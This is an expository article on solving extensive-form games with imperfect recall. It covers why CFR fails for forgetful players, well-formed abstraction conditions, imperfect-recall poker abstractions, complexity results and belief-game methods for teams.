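Even if a forgetful player's total regret were low, this would not guarantee an equilibrium, because the average strategy may not earn the average payoff of the strategies being averaged. In the guessing game of Waugh and colleagues, two strategies each guarantee a payoff of 1/2, but averaging them at each information set produces a strategy that earns −5/2.

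In the forgetting tree with Ll = 1 and Rr = 2, a player who uses L-l in half the rounds and R-r in the other half earns 1.5 on average. Averaging the two strategies at each information set gives every action probability 1/2, which earns ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 0.75. Weighting the rounds differently at the merged set would not reproduce the original average, because no behavior strategy here can use both first moves and always choose l after L and r after R.

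We can see how this breaks the link between regret and equilibrium by returning to the opponent who guesses whether the ending is Ll or Rr, in the game where the player loses 3 if the moves do not match. Suppose four rounds go as follows.

| Round | Player | Opponent's guess | Player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L-l | Ll | −1 |
| 2 | L-l | Rr | +1 |
| 3 | R-r | Ll | +1 |
| 4 | R-r | Rr | −1 |

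The player and the opponent each earned 0 in total. No fixed strategy would have earned the player more against these guesses, and no fixed guess would have earned the opponent more, so neither has any regret. But the player's average strategy randomizes evenly at both moves, which loses 3/2 per round, and switching to L-l would earn 0. The average strategies are far from an equilibrium, and this game has no equilibrium in behavior strategies.

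*Solving Extensive-Form Games Using Imperfect Recall Abstractions* (Čermák, 2018) attributes the failure of regret minimization to the fact that its guarantees hold only if blending two strategies never does worse than the average of their results. A properly weighted blend does exactly as well as that average when the player has perfect recall, but a blend can do much worse when the player forgets. In the game of Bošanský and colleagues, L-l and R-r each lose nothing against a player 2 who continues, but their blend loses $x/2$.

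Čermák shows that the same problem affects fictitious play, an older method in which each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the opponent's average strategy so far. Its proof of convergence also requires the average strategy to earn the average payoff. When Čermák ran fictitious play and CFR on this game, neither found reasonable strategies.

### The sequence form

Linear programming is another standard way to solve two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall. It finds the best value of a linear expression subject to linear constraints. To use it, researchers write strategies in sequence form, which Carminati and colleagues trace to Romanovskii and a later rediscovery by von Stengel. The sequence form describes a strategy by the probability $r$ that the player takes each possible sequence of their own actions. In the remembering version of the small tree, the constraints are

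$$r(L) + r(R) = 1, \quad r(Ll) + r(Lr) = r(L), \quad r(Rl) + r(Rr) = r(R),$$

and no probability may be negative. With the payoffs Ll = 3 and Rl = −10, the player's expected payoff is $3\,r(Ll) - 10\,r(Rl)$. Everything here is linear. A behavior strategy would instead give the payoff $3\,p\,q_L - 10(1-p)\,q_R$, which multiplies unknowns together.

With perfect recall, each action at an information set is the last action of exactly one sequence, so the program needs only one number per action. Waugh and colleagues explain that forgetting breaks this correspondence. In the version with forgetting, l at the merged set is the last action of both Ll and Rl, and one number for l would not determine how much belongs to each sequence.

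We could keep a separate number for each sequence, but the three constraints would then be the same as in the remembering version. They allow $r(Ll) = r(Rr) = 1/2$, which lets the second move depend on a first move that the player has forgotten, so the program would solve the wrong game. Čermák adds that this would not save computer memory either, because merging information sets leaves the number of sequences unchanged.

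To enforce the rule that the player acts the same way after L and after R, we need a further constraint:

$$r(Ll)\cdot r(R) = r(Rl)\cdot r(L).$$

When both first moves have positive probability, this constraint requires the player to choose l with the same probability after each. The constraint multiplies unknowns, so the program is no longer linear.

An opponent who forgets causes a separate difficulty for the linear program, which has a variable for the best payoff the opponent can get at each of their information sets. With perfect recall, only one sequence of the opponent's own actions leads to each set, so this payoff depends only on the player's strategy and chance. If two of the opponent's actions lead to the same set, the payoff also depends on which one the opponent took. Čermák shows that linear constraints cannot express this dependence.

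## Which kinds of forgetting keep regret low?

CFR can keep regret low at every information set and still leave a forgetful player with large regret in the whole game. Designers of game-playing programs make players forget anyway, because merging information sets saves memory. Some kinds of forgetting provably do no harm, and others worked well in poker programs without such a guarantee.

### Why designers make players forget

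In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards. Shared cards are then dealt face up, first three (the flop), then a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river). Players bet before the flop and after each deal. Limit hold'em fixes the size of every bet, while no-limit hold'em lets a player bet any amount up to all their chips. Waugh and colleagues put the two-player limit game at about $10^{18}$ histories and the no-limit game at about $10^{71}$. They estimated that storing a single strategy would take petabytes even for limit hold'em.

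Programmers therefore solve an abstraction and use its strategy in the real game. They usually sort hands into "buckets", groups of hands that the program treats as the same. With perfect recall, the program has to remember every bucket it has been in, so each distinction made early in the hand multiplies the number of information sets in all later rounds. With ten buckets per round, there are 10 possible bucket sequences before the flop and 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 on the river.

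A program that forgets its earlier buckets avoids this multiplication. *Evaluating State-Space Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Burch and colleagues, 2013) compares two abstractions of limit hold'em that take up almost exactly the same space. In the table, a betting situation is a sequence of bets after which a player has to act. The number of information sets is the number of buckets times the number of betting situations.

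| Round | Betting situations | Buckets with perfect recall | Information sets | Buckets with forgetting | Information sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flop | 8 | 10 | 80 | 169 | 1,352 |
| Flop | 70 | 100 | 7,000 | 9,000 | 630,000 |
| Turn | 630 | 1,000 | 630,000 | 9,000 | 5.67 million |
| River | 5,670 | 10,000 | 56.7 million | 9,000 | 51.03 million |

Each abstraction has about 57.3 million information sets. The forgetful one distinguishes all 169 strategically distinct starting hands and has 90 times as many flop buckets as the other. To make room for these, it gives up a tenth of its river buckets, since removing one river bucket makes room for 9 on the turn or 81 on the flop. A program with perfect recall cannot trade buckets between rounds this way. If it distinguished all 169 starting hands, it would have room for only four buckets in each later round.

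### A poker game with dice

Lanctot and colleagues use a small game, die-roll poker, to show how forgetting can be harmless. Two players each put one chip in the pot and roll their own private die. They bet, each roll a second private die, and bet again. If nobody folds, the player with the higher dice total wins the pot. Raises are two chips in the first round and four in the second, with at most two raises per round.

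Suppose that in the second round players remember the betting and the sum of their two dice, but not the separate rolls. Each player then has 11 possible sums instead of 36 possible pairs of rolls. The number of regrets CFR has to store for the whole game falls from 2,610 to 860, or by 67%.

This version lacks perfect recall and even A-loss recall, because players forget their first roll and this loss cannot be traced to a forgotten action. However, what they forget does not affect any decision they have left. A player who rolled 1 and then 5 is in the same position as one who rolled 4 and then 2, because both have a total of 6 and the opponent has not seen the dice in either case.

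### The four conditions

Lanctot and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. Take a game in which players forget, and a perfect recall refinement of it, which splits its information sets finely enough that nobody forgets anything. Let $J$ and $J'$ be two information sets of player $i$ in the refinement that the forgetful game merges. The forgetful game is well-formed if, for every such pair, we can match each ending $z$ that can follow $J$ with exactly one ending $\phi(z)$ that can follow $J'$, so that four conditions hold:

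1. Payoffs are proportional. There is a constant $k \ge 0$ with $u_i(z) = k\,u_i(\phi(z))$ for every $z$.
2. Chance probabilities are proportional. There is a constant $\ell \ge 0$ with $\pi_c(z) = \ell\,\pi_c(\phi(z))$ for every $z$.
3. In the forgetful game, the opponents have the same own sequences on the way to $z$ as on the way to $\phi(z)$, so they never notice a difference between the two.
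4. In the forgetful game, player $i$ has the same own sequence from $J$ to $z$ as from $J'$ to $\phi(z)$, so player $i$ does not notice a difference later either.

In die-roll poker, we match each ending after the rolls 1 and 5 with the ending after 4 and 2 that has the same betting and the same opponent rolls. The payoffs are equal because only the sum counts, and the chance probabilities are equal because the dice are fair, so $k = \ell = 1$. The opponent cannot see the player's rolls, and the player never recovers the forgotten roll. Every game with perfect recall is also well-formed, since it can serve as its own refinement.

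Whether a game is well-formed depends on its payoffs. The forgetting version of the small tree, with Ll = 3, Lr = 0, Rl = −10 and Rr = 0, is not well-formed. Condition 4 requires us to match Ll with Rl, because the player takes the action l in both, and no constant $k \ge 0$ scales −10 to 3. If Rl were 6, the game would be well-formed, because $k = 1/2$ would work for both pairs of endings. A-loss recall neither implies well-formedness nor follows from it. It depends only on the tree and its information sets, and the small tree has it whatever the payoffs are.

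### Why the bound survives

Consider the counterfactual value of an action $a$ at $J$. It is a sum over endings, and each term multiplies the probabilities due to chance and the opponents, the probabilities of the player's own later actions, and the payoff. Moving from $\phi(z)$ to $z$ multiplies chance's part by $\ell$ and the payoff by $k$. The opponents' part stays the same by condition 3, and the player's later part stays the same by condition 4. Every term therefore changes by the same factor, and so do the regrets:

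$$R^{T,+}(J,a) = k\,\ell\,R^{T,+}(J',a).$$

Merging information sets adds their regrets, so a positive regret can cancel a negative one, as it did in the previous section. Proportional regrets have the same sign, so they cannot cancel. Here are the regrets for the action l in the small tree after one round of CFR.

| Payoff at Rl | Regret after L | Regret after R | Regret at the merged set |
|---|---|---|---|
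| −10 | +1.5 | −5 | −3.5 |
| 6 | +1.5 | +3 | +4.5 |

With −10, the merged regret has the wrong sign for a player who has chosen L. With 6, the merged regret is higher for l, the better action after either first move. CFR then switches to R and l in round 2 and earns 6, the highest payoff in the tree.

Regret matching uses only the ratios between regrets, so multiplying them all by a positive constant does not change the strategy. If forgetting only scales the regrets in this way, a program that forgets plays every round exactly as it would with full memory.

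Since regret is low at every small set, the inequality that bounds total regret by the sum of local regrets applies to the refinement, which has perfect recall. The result is

$$\frac{\breve R_i^T}{T} \le \frac{\Delta\,K\sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $\breve R_i^T$ is the player's regret in the refinement and $K$ adds up, over the merged information sets, the largest value of $k\ell$ in each. If all the constants are 1, as in die-roll poker, $K$ is the number of information sets in the smaller game. Merging then improves the guarantee as well as saving memory.

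The regret on the left compares the forgetful player with every strategy in the refinement, including those that use the forgotten information. In the long run, a die-roll poker player who remembers only the sum of the two rolls does as well as the best fixed strategy that uses each roll separately.

Low regret still does not guarantee an equilibrium, because the argument connecting them uses average strategies, which weight each round's strategy by the player's own reach probability. A player who rolled 4 first may have raised more often than one who rolled 1, so the weights can differ between 4-then-2 and 1-then-5 even though each round's strategy treats them alike. The correct averages can therefore differ too, but a program that stores one average for the merged set does not record the difference.

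The conditions are not equally necessary. Lanctot and colleagues show that condition 4 can be loosened to let a player recover forgotten information later, provided the game continues the same way after both sets. But the deadlocked game in the previous section breaks only condition 3, since player 2 can see the exact case player 1 has forgotten. Lanctot and colleagues add that a similar game can break only condition 2.

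### Payoffs that are nearly proportional

Exact proportionality is rare, so Lanctot and colleagues also define skew well-formed games. These satisfy conditions 2 to 4, but the payoffs need only be proportional up to an error:

$$\left|u_i(z) - k\,u_i(\phi(z))\right| \le \delta.$$

The bound on average regret then has a second term,

$$\frac{\breve R_i^T}{T} \le \frac{\Delta\,K\sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt{T}} + \sum_I |P(I)|\,\delta_I,$$

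where $|P(I)|$ is the number of smaller sets merged into $I$, and $\delta_I$ is the largest error among them, multiplied by the chance constant $\ell$. More rounds of CFR shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged.

One example is die-roll poker with a bonus. At a showdown, if player 1's second roll was even, player 2 pays player 1 a fixed fraction of the pot. Rolling 1 then 5 is no longer equivalent to rolling 4 then 2, because only the latter earns the bonus.

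The regret bound is too weak to guarantee anything in this game. The pot can reach 26 chips, so a bonus of 1% makes payoffs differ by up to 0.26. A merged set for the sum 7 contains six pairs of rolls, so it alone can add 6 × 0.26 = 1.56 chips to the bound. Over all of player 1's information sets, the total exceeds the difference between player 1's best and worst possible results. When Lanctot and colleagues ran CFR on games like this, regret rose with the size of the bonus but stayed far below the bound.

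### Testing milder and harsher forgetting

The experiments also included two larger games, each with about $10^{10}$ histories. In phantom tic-tac-toe, players cannot see each other's marks. A player who picks a square the opponent already holds must keep trying until they find a free one, and the opponent does not learn how many attempts it took. In Bluff, also known as liar's dice, each player rolls two hidden dice. The players take turns making higher and higher claims about all four dice until one accuses the other of bluffing.

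In each experiment, CFR controlled both players in a version of the game where they forget something. Lanctot and colleagues then measured the sum of the two players' average regrets in the full game, where players can remember everything.

| Game | What players forget | Well-formed? | Memory saved | Regret in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die-roll poker | The separate rolls, but not their sum | Yes | 67% | Same as with full memory |
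| Phantom tic-tac-toe | The order of failed attempts within a turn | Yes | 20% | Same as with full memory |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | The order of their successful moves | No | 87% | Does not approach zero, but is slightly lower than in the next two rows |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | How failures and successes alternated | No | 90% | Does not approach zero |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | All order | No | 99.6% | Does not approach zero |
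| Bluff | All but the last eight claims | No | 85% | Very slightly higher |
| Bluff | All but the last claim | No | 99.99% | Highest of the Bluff versions |

The theory covers only the first two rows. Forgetting the order of failed attempts within a turn is harmless because the order affects neither the squares left to try nor the payoffs. The player still remembers the turn in which each failure happened, so the opponent's sequences also match.

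The other versions break condition 3. In Bluff, for example, a player forgets early claims that the opponent heard and may have responded to. Regret rose gradually as players remembered fewer claims. Lanctot and colleagues take this as a sign that a weaker version of condition 3 might still give a bound, but they did not find one.

### Bounds that do not depend on the algorithm

Condition 2 is a serious limitation in card games. Dice are independent, so a player's rolls give no information about the opponent's, but holding an ace makes it less likely that the opponent has one. If two hands contain different cards, the ratio of chance probabilities can change from one ending to the next, in which case no single constant $\ell$ fits them all.

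*Extensive-Form Game Imperfect-Recall Abstractions With Bounds* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2014) relaxes this condition with a class called chance-relaxed skew well-formed games, which allows errors in the payoffs and the chance probabilities. The chance errors are differences in how likely chance is to lead from the merged set to the matched endings, and in how likely the matched histories are within their own information sets. The conditions on the players' own sequences stay the same.

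They prove that a strategy with low regret at each information set of such an abstraction is an approximate equilibrium in the original game, whether CFR or some other method found it. The error terms are much smaller than those of Lanctot and colleagues because the bound weights each error by the probability that play reaches it, and adds errors along a single path of play instead of over all information sets. In die-roll poker, a player makes at most four decisions in a game but has more than a hundred information sets. In larger games the difference can be exponential.

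The bound can also help a designer decide what to forget. Kroer and Sandholm treat the increase in the bound from merging two information sets as the distance between them, so choosing which sets to merge becomes a clustering problem. When all payoffs are on the same scale, these distances form a metric. If the sets also differ only in the players' actions, a known method merges sets at one level of the tree with an error at most twice the smallest possible.

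The bound does not provide an algorithm for finding a good strategy in the smaller game. Kroer and Sandholm acknowledge that no algorithm was known for computing equilibria in games with imperfect recall.

The conditions also don't describe the abstractions that poker programs use. Four years later, Kroer and Sandholm, in *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds*, observed that the best practical methods violate the requirement that matched endings share the same sequences. They derived an exact formula for the error without this requirement, but its value depends on the strategy, so a designer can compute it only after solving the abstraction. They also gave a counterexample showing that, in some games, large errors can't be ruled out without an assumption of this kind.

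### Removing actions

A designer can also shrink a game by removing actions, which is called action abstraction. No-limit hold'em needs it because a player may have hundreds of possible bets at each turn. Waugh and colleagues gave each player 1,000 chips and allowed only three raise sizes: the pot, ten times the pot, and all of the player's chips.

Removing actions from a game with perfect recall does not by itself make a player forget anything, because the histories left in each information set still share the same sequence of that player's own actions.

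When an opponent in the real game makes a bet that the smaller game does not contain, the program needs a translation, a rule that replaces the actual bet with one from the smaller game. Suppose the opponent bets five times the pot and the program treats this as a pot-sized bet. If there is no more betting, a hand must win at least one time in three to justify calling a pot-sized bet, because the caller risks one pot to win two. Against the actual bet, the caller risks five pots to win six, so the hand must win at least 5/11 of the time, or about 45%. The program will therefore call with hands that are too weak. It will also use the wrong pot size in any later round.

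Kroer and Sandholm's framework handles removed actions by mapping each one to an action kept in the smaller game. Suppose the designer maps a bet of 80% of the pot to a pot-sized bet, and the solution assigns the pot-sized bet a probability of 0.4. In the real game, the player may divide that 0.4 between the two sizes. The error depends on how much payoffs and probabilities differ after the two bets. The framework also gives the first bounds for approximate equilibria of the smaller game, which matters because solving it exactly often takes too much computation.

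### Poker programs that forget

Waugh and colleagues were the first to build poker programs on this idea, though without any guarantee. They used CFR to solve abstractions with and without perfect recall, then played the resulting programs against each other. They measured the results in millibets, or thousandths of a small bet, the smaller of the two fixed bet sizes in limit hold'em.

In a comparison of three limit hold'em programs, forgetting alone made almost no difference to performance. Each program had about 23 million information sets. One remembered its bucket from every round, one forgot only its starting hand, and one forgot everything except its current bucket. None beat another by more than 1 millibet per hand, which is within the margin of error of 2 millibets.

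Forgetting helped when designers used the space it freed to store a new kind of information. A poker hand may be strong because of the player's private cards or because of the shared cards, which the opponent can also use. Buckets based only on the chance of winning do not separate these cases. When Waugh and colleagues added buckets for types of shared cards, programs with imperfect recall played about as well as a perfect-recall program nearly twice as large. A larger imperfect-recall program beat the perfect-recall program of similar size by 7 millibets per hand. It also won the limit equilibrium event at the 2008 AAAI Computer Poker Competition.

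In no-limit hold'em, forgetting helped without any new information. The small programs in the next table have eight buckets per round or the equivalent. The large ones have twelve, which makes them roughly five times as big. The margin of error is 64 millibets per hand.

| Winner | Loser | Margin (millibets per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Small, forgets every earlier round | Small, perfect recall | 327 |
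| Small, forgets every earlier round | Large, perfect recall | 134 |
| Large, forgets the starting hand | Large, perfect recall | 173 |
| Large, forgets the starting hand | Small, perfect recall | 386 |
| Large, perfect recall | Small, perfect recall | 435 |

Waugh and colleagues suggest that the all-in bet explains the difference from limit hold'em. A player deciding whether to risk every chip needs to know how strong their hand is now, and the forgetful programs had the finest information about that. But the last two rows show that the large perfect-recall program won more from the weakest opponent than the large forgetful program did, even though it lost to the forgetful program directly.

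Matches can mislead because a program may do well against particular opponents and still have weaknesses that others could use. An alternative measure is exploitability, the average amount a program loses to an opponent who knows its strategy and plays a best response. But solving a finer abstraction sometimes produces a more exploitable strategy, even with perfect recall.

Johanson and colleagues measured both. They built twelve abstractions of limit hold'em with about 57.3 million information sets each, half with perfect recall and half without, and varied how they grouped hands. Older methods grouped hands by average chance of winning, which puts a pair of fours (57.0%) with the jack and ten of spades (57.5%). But the pair usually ends up with a middling chance of winning, while the jack and ten become either strong or weak once the shared cards appear. Newer methods compare the whole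 distribution of outcomes, so they separate the two hands.

Every forgetful program beat every program with perfect recall. The best forgetful program won 24.8 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the perfect-recall program that grouped hands in the same way. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.)

When CFR produced the strategies, these two programs were almost equally exploitable, at 282.4 and 282.9. Johanson and colleagues then used CFR-BR, a variant that searches for the least exploitable strategy an abstraction can express.

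| Abstraction (newer grouping unless noted) | Exploitability with CFR-BR (thousandths of a big blind per hand) |
|---|---|
| Perfect recall | 84.0 |
| Forgetting, with the same number of buckets in each round | 89.8 |
| Forgetting, with buckets moved to earlier rounds | 64.8 |
| Perfect recall, older grouping | 89.6 |
| Forgetting, with buckets moved, older grouping | 94.8 |

Forgetting by itself made the program slightly worse. The improvement came from moving buckets from the river to the earlier rounds, which only a forgetful program can do, and it depended on a good way of grouping hands. CFR-BR has a convergence guarantee only for perfect recall, so the forgetful abstractions may contain better strategies than the ones it found.

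Forgetting became standard in strong poker programs. Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm used it in a champion no-limit program, together with a version of CFR that runs on many computers at once.

### The cost of forgetting everything

These programs often grouped hands only by what could still happen, forgetting all earlier rounds. In their 2026 conference paper *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall*, Fu, Yin and colleagues measured how much information this loses. They counted how many kinds of hand a program with unlimited buckets could distinguish by grouping hands this way, and how many it could distinguish if it also kept the corresponding classification from each earlier round.

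| Round | Different hands, ignoring equivalent suits | Distinguishable without history | Distinguishable with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flop | 169 | 169 | 169 |
| Flop | 1,286,792 | 1,137,132 | 1,241,210 |
| Turn | 55,190,538 | 2,337,912 | 42,040,233 |
| River | 2,428,287,420 | 20,687 | 638,585,633 |

When history is ignored, the number of kinds of hand falls sharply on the river, even though players have seen the most cards by then. With no cards to come, hands differ only in how many of the opponent's 990 possible hands they beat, tie or lose to, and many hands have the same counts. Fu and colleagues prove that the leading method of this type cannot make finer distinctions than these, however many buckets it uses. They say that DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus, three programs that defeated top professionals at no-limit hold'em, all used that method.

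Researchers tested the effect of forgetting history in a smaller game that a computer can evaluate exactly. It uses 40 cards, with two private cards for each player, two shared cards that appear one at a time, and three rounds of betting. The last round has 62,020 different hands, of which a program without history can distinguish 3,957 and a program with history 51,228. The strategies without history were significantly more exploitable, while those with history were almost as good as strategies that distinguished every hand.

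That comparison favors the program that kept history, because it had 13 times as many kinds of hand in the last round. In *KrwEmd*, the same group (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) removed this advantage by giving both programs the same number of buckets. Their method describes a hand by its chances of winning, tying and losing in the current round and each earlier one, then groups similar hands, with weights that set how much each round counts.

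Keeping some history was better for every choice of weights the researchers tried, both when the two programs had 3,957 buckets each in the last round and when they had 396 each. The current round mattered most. In the smaller test, the best weights were 16 for the current round, 4 for the one before and 1 for the first. The worst weights in both tests gave the earliest round the most importance. The researchers expect the same result in full-size hold'em, but they could not check this because measuring exploitability for many abstractions of that game takes too much computation.

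These results do not contradict those of Johanson and colleagues, who compared forgetful programs with programs that had perfect recall. The method in *KrwEmd* also lacks perfect recall, since it merges hands whose pasts are similar but not identical, and it can still move buckets between rounds. The size of a program also matters, because a program that ignores history can distinguish only 20,687 kinds of river hand. The largest abstraction that Johanson and colleagues tested had 18,630 river buckets, which is below that limit. A program with much more memory would gain nothing from river buckets beyond the limit unless it used history.

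## How can games with imperfect recall be solved instead?

The poker programs in the last section still used CFR, and their designers chose carefully what the programs would forget. This choice isn't available when the forgetting is part of the problem, as it is for a team that cannot communicate or a driver who cannot tell two intersections apart. Methods for these games start from the player's payoff, which is a polynomial in the probabilities the player chooses.

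### The payoff as a polynomial

In the forgetting tree with payoffs Ll = 3, Lr = 0, Rl = −10 and Rr = 0, a player who chooses L with probability $p$ and l with probability $q$ earns on average

$$3pq - 10(1-p)q.$$

The best strategy maximizes this polynomial over values of $p$ and $q$ between 0 and 1. The maximum is 3, at $p = q = 1$. The absentminded driver's expected payoff, $1 + 2p - 3p^2$, is also a polynomial. The same is true in any one-player game, because the expected payoff is the sum of each ending's payoff times the probabilities of the actions leading to it. With perfect recall, the sequence form makes the problem linear by replacing each product of unknowns with a single unknown, but this method does not work when the player has imperfect recall.

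The probabilities at each information set must be nonnegative and add up to 1. All such lists of probabilities form a simplex, so the player has to maximize a polynomial over several simplices at once, one for each information set.

Squares such as the driver's $p^2$ appear in the expected payoff only when a player is absentminded. Otherwise, each term of the payoff contains at most one probability from each information set, and some pure strategy is optimal, as Isbell showed.

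Conversely, every polynomial over simplices is the payoff of some game with a forgetful player. Tewolde and colleagues credit the result to a 2020 paper by Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan and a 2023 paper by Tewolde, Oesterheld and others. They illustrate it with the polynomial $2x^2y - 3xyz$, where $x$, $y$ and $z$ lie between 0 and 1.

The game has one information set for each variable, and the player there goes on with probability $x$, $y$ or $z$ or else stops. Chance first picks one of the two terms with probability 1/2. If it picks $2x^2y$, the player passes through the set for $x$ twice and the set for $y$ once, and earns 4 for going on every time. If it picks $-3xyz$, the player passes through each set once and loses 6 for going on every time. Stopping anywhere earns 0. The average payoff is

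$$\tfrac12\cdot 4x^2y - \tfrac12\cdot 6xyz = 2x^2y - 3xyz,$$

and the best strategy always goes on at $x$ and $y$ and always stops at $z$, for a payoff of 2.

### Why these games are hard

Solving a forgetful player's game is therefore as hard as maximizing polynomials in general. A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check and a fast method for solving the problem would yield fast methods for thousands of others, such as scheduling and routing. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved in 1992 that finding the best strategy is this hard even for a single player who is not absentminded.

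Carminati and colleagues give a short proof, based on one by Francis Chu and Joseph Halpern. It uses a logical formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", each with three variables. Deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause is a well-known NP-complete problem. The proof turns the formula into a game:

1. Chance picks a clause at random, and then one of its three variables.
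2. The player sees the variable, but not the clause, and sets it to true or false.
3. The player forgets all this, sees the clause and points to one of its variables.
4. The player wins if they point to the variable that chance picked and the value they gave it makes the clause true.

The player's plan for step 2 gives every variable a value. In step 3 the player can only guess, and is right one time in three. The player does best by pointing to a variable whose planned value makes the clause true, if there is one. The chance of winning is therefore one third of the share of clauses that the plan satisfies. A fast method for finding the best strategy would also be a fast way to tell whether the formula can be satisfied.

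A player with perfect recall would find the same game easy. They would always point to the right variable and, in step 2, give each variable whichever value makes more of its clauses true.

Even an approximate answer is hard to compute. Tewolde and colleagues report that it is NP-complete to decide whether a player can earn some target amount or must fall short of it by a fixed margin.

In games with an opponent, the difficulty of solving them depends on which players forget and how the players randomize. Carminati and colleagues determined this difficulty for the cases where both players forget, in games where players always know how many actions have occurred.

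| Strategies | One player forgets | Both players forget |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed (equilibrium) | NP-complete | $\Delta_2^P$-complete |
| Behavior (maxmin value) | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |

The class $\Delta_2^P$ contains the problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could answer any NP question in a single step. Finding an equilibrium in mixed strategies is in this class. Because any weighted average of two mixed strategies is also a mixed strategy, standard optimization methods can approach an equilibrium step by step. Each step requires only a best response to a given strategy, which the computer can find by answering NP questions.

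The class $\Sigma_2^P$ contains questions about whether some choice works against every possible reply. Behavior strategies lead to such questions because a mixture of two of them is generally not a behavior strategy, so the step-by-step method fails. The solver instead has to find a good strategy and check it against all the opponent's replies, and this check is itself hard when the opponent forgets. Computer scientists generally believe that $\Sigma_2^P$ contains harder problems than $\Delta_2^P$. Both results hold even without chance moves.

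### Games that are easy to solve

One way to avoid these results is to look for kinds of forgetting that allow fast algorithms. One is A-loss recall, in which players lose information only by forgetting their own actions. A single player with A-loss recall can solve the perfect recall refinement by working backward from the last move, then follow the resulting pure strategy in the original game. In the small tree, the best strategy for a player who remembers is L-lr. Dropping the instruction for the branch they never reach gives L-l, the best strategy for a player who forgets.

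In a game against an opponent, the difficulty of computing what a player can guarantee depends on which of them forgets. Gimbert and colleagues list the known results for behavior strategies. If the opponent has A-loss recall and the player has perfect recall, the computation is fast because the opponent always has a pure best reply. If the roles are reversed, the problem is NP-hard, since the player may need to randomize and cannot correlate their random choices.

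Gimbert and colleagues extended the easy class in 2025 to games that gain A-loss recall when their moves are put in a different order. In their game of Alice, Bob and a three-sided die, the partners win by matching on 0 or 2 and by differing on 1, and Alice learns only whether the roll is a 2. Let $y$ be the probability that she chooses heads after a 2, and $b$ the probability that Bob chooses heads. The chance of winning is

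$$\tfrac13\big(1 + yb + (1-y)(1-b)\big).$$

Alice's choice after a 0 or 1 does not affect the partners' chance of winning, because she treats those two rolls alike and any choice that makes them win on one makes them lose on the other. They can always match on a 2, which gives them a 2/3 chance of winning overall.

Gimbert and colleagues can solve such games in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. Reordering the moves no longer helps in another version of the game, where Bob sees Alice's choice but not the die. Cases like this need the general conversion to A-loss recall, which can make the game exponentially larger.

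### Replacing the team with a coordinator

Carminati and colleagues instead convert the game into an equivalent one with perfect recall, called the belief game, and solve that with CFR. Their method works for any kind of forgetting except absentmindedness, provided that players always know how many actions have occurred. The solution is an equilibrium in mixed strategies, so members of a team may agree on a random plan before play but cannot communicate during it.

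In one example, two partners play against an opponent. Chance picks 0 or 1 and shows it to the first partner, who announces either number aloud. The second partner and the opponent then each guess what chance picked. The partners win 1 if the second partner is right and the opponent is wrong, and otherwise lose 1.

If the partners randomize separately, they lose at least 1/2 on average, because the opponent learns whatever the second partner learns from the announcement. If they share a secret coin toss before play, they can average 0. On heads, the first partner tells the truth. On tails, the first partner lies and the second reverses the announcement. The second partner is then always right, and the opponent learns nothing from the announcement.

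The belief game replaces the partners with a coordinator who sees only what the whole team knows. The coordinator cannot see the number chance picked, and so gives the first partner a prescription, which is an instruction for each possible number. The four prescriptions are to tell the truth, lie, always say 0 and always say 1.

Suppose the announcement is 0. The coordinator remembers the prescription and can work out which numbers are still possible:

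| Prescription to the first partner | Chance's number, if the announcement is 0 | Useful instruction to the second partner |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 0 | Guess 0 |
| Lie | 1 | Guess 1 |
| Always say 0 | 0 or 1 | Either guess |
| Always say 1 | (cannot happen) | (none) |

The set of possibilities is the coordinator's belief. The coordinator has perfect recall because they never forget a prescription or a belief. Carminati and colleagues prove that each pure strategy of the team corresponds to exactly one pure strategy of the coordinator, with the same payoffs. The team doesn't need an actual coordinator, because the partners can draw one of the coordinator's pure strategies at random before play and each work out what the coordinator would have told them.

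The disadvantage is size. The coordinator must choose an action for every situation a team member might be in, so the number of prescriptions grows exponentially with the amount of private information. In the belief game, these choices also multiply from one move to the next. For a game with at most $b$ actions at each node and at most $d$ moves, the number of nodes can reach

$$b^{(2k+1)d}.$$

Here $k$ is the game's information complexity, roughly the number of information sets whose choices matter to the coordinator at one time. It is 1 if all teammates know the same things. In the example it is 3, because the coordinator's position after an announcement depends on what the first partner would say after a 0, what that partner would say after a 1, and what the second partner guesses.

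Much of the belief game is repetition. Suppose chance picked 0, the first partner said 0 and the second partner guessed 0. The rest of the game is the same whether the prescription was "tell the truth" or "always say 0", but the belief game contains a separate copy for each. Carminati and colleagues merge such copies into a graph in which several paths can lead to the same belief. They build it directly from the original game. For each player, it has at most

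$$|\mathcal{H}|\,(b+1)^{k+1}$$

edges, where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of histories in the original game. The number of moves no longer appears in the exponent. CFR produces the same strategies on the graph as on the belief game, with less work per round.

They compared this method with column generation, the leading earlier approach. Column generation starts with a few joint plans for the team, finds an equilibrium using only those plans, adds the team's best reply to the opponent's equilibrium strategy, and repeats. The games in the next table have two partners against one opponent. The times include building the graph and are for reaching an error of $10^{-4}$. Leduc poker adds a shared card and a second round of betting to Kuhn poker.

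| Game | Histories | $k$ | Belief game nodes | Graph edges (team) | Time with the graph | Time with column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 8 cards | 8,401 | 16 | 618 million | 15.6 million | 1 min 38 s | 0.3 s |
| Kuhn poker, 12 cards | 33,001 | 24 | Too large | Too large | Ran out of memory | 1.4 s |
| Leduc poker, 9 cards | 12,688 | 6 | 1.3 million | 49,005 | 0.5 s | 46 s |
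| Leduc poker, 15 cards | 98,606 | 10 | 1.8 billion | 3.5 million | 21 s | 28 min |
| Leduc poker, 6 cards, more bets | 1.3 million | 4 | 178 million | 4.2 million | 43 s | Over 6 hours |
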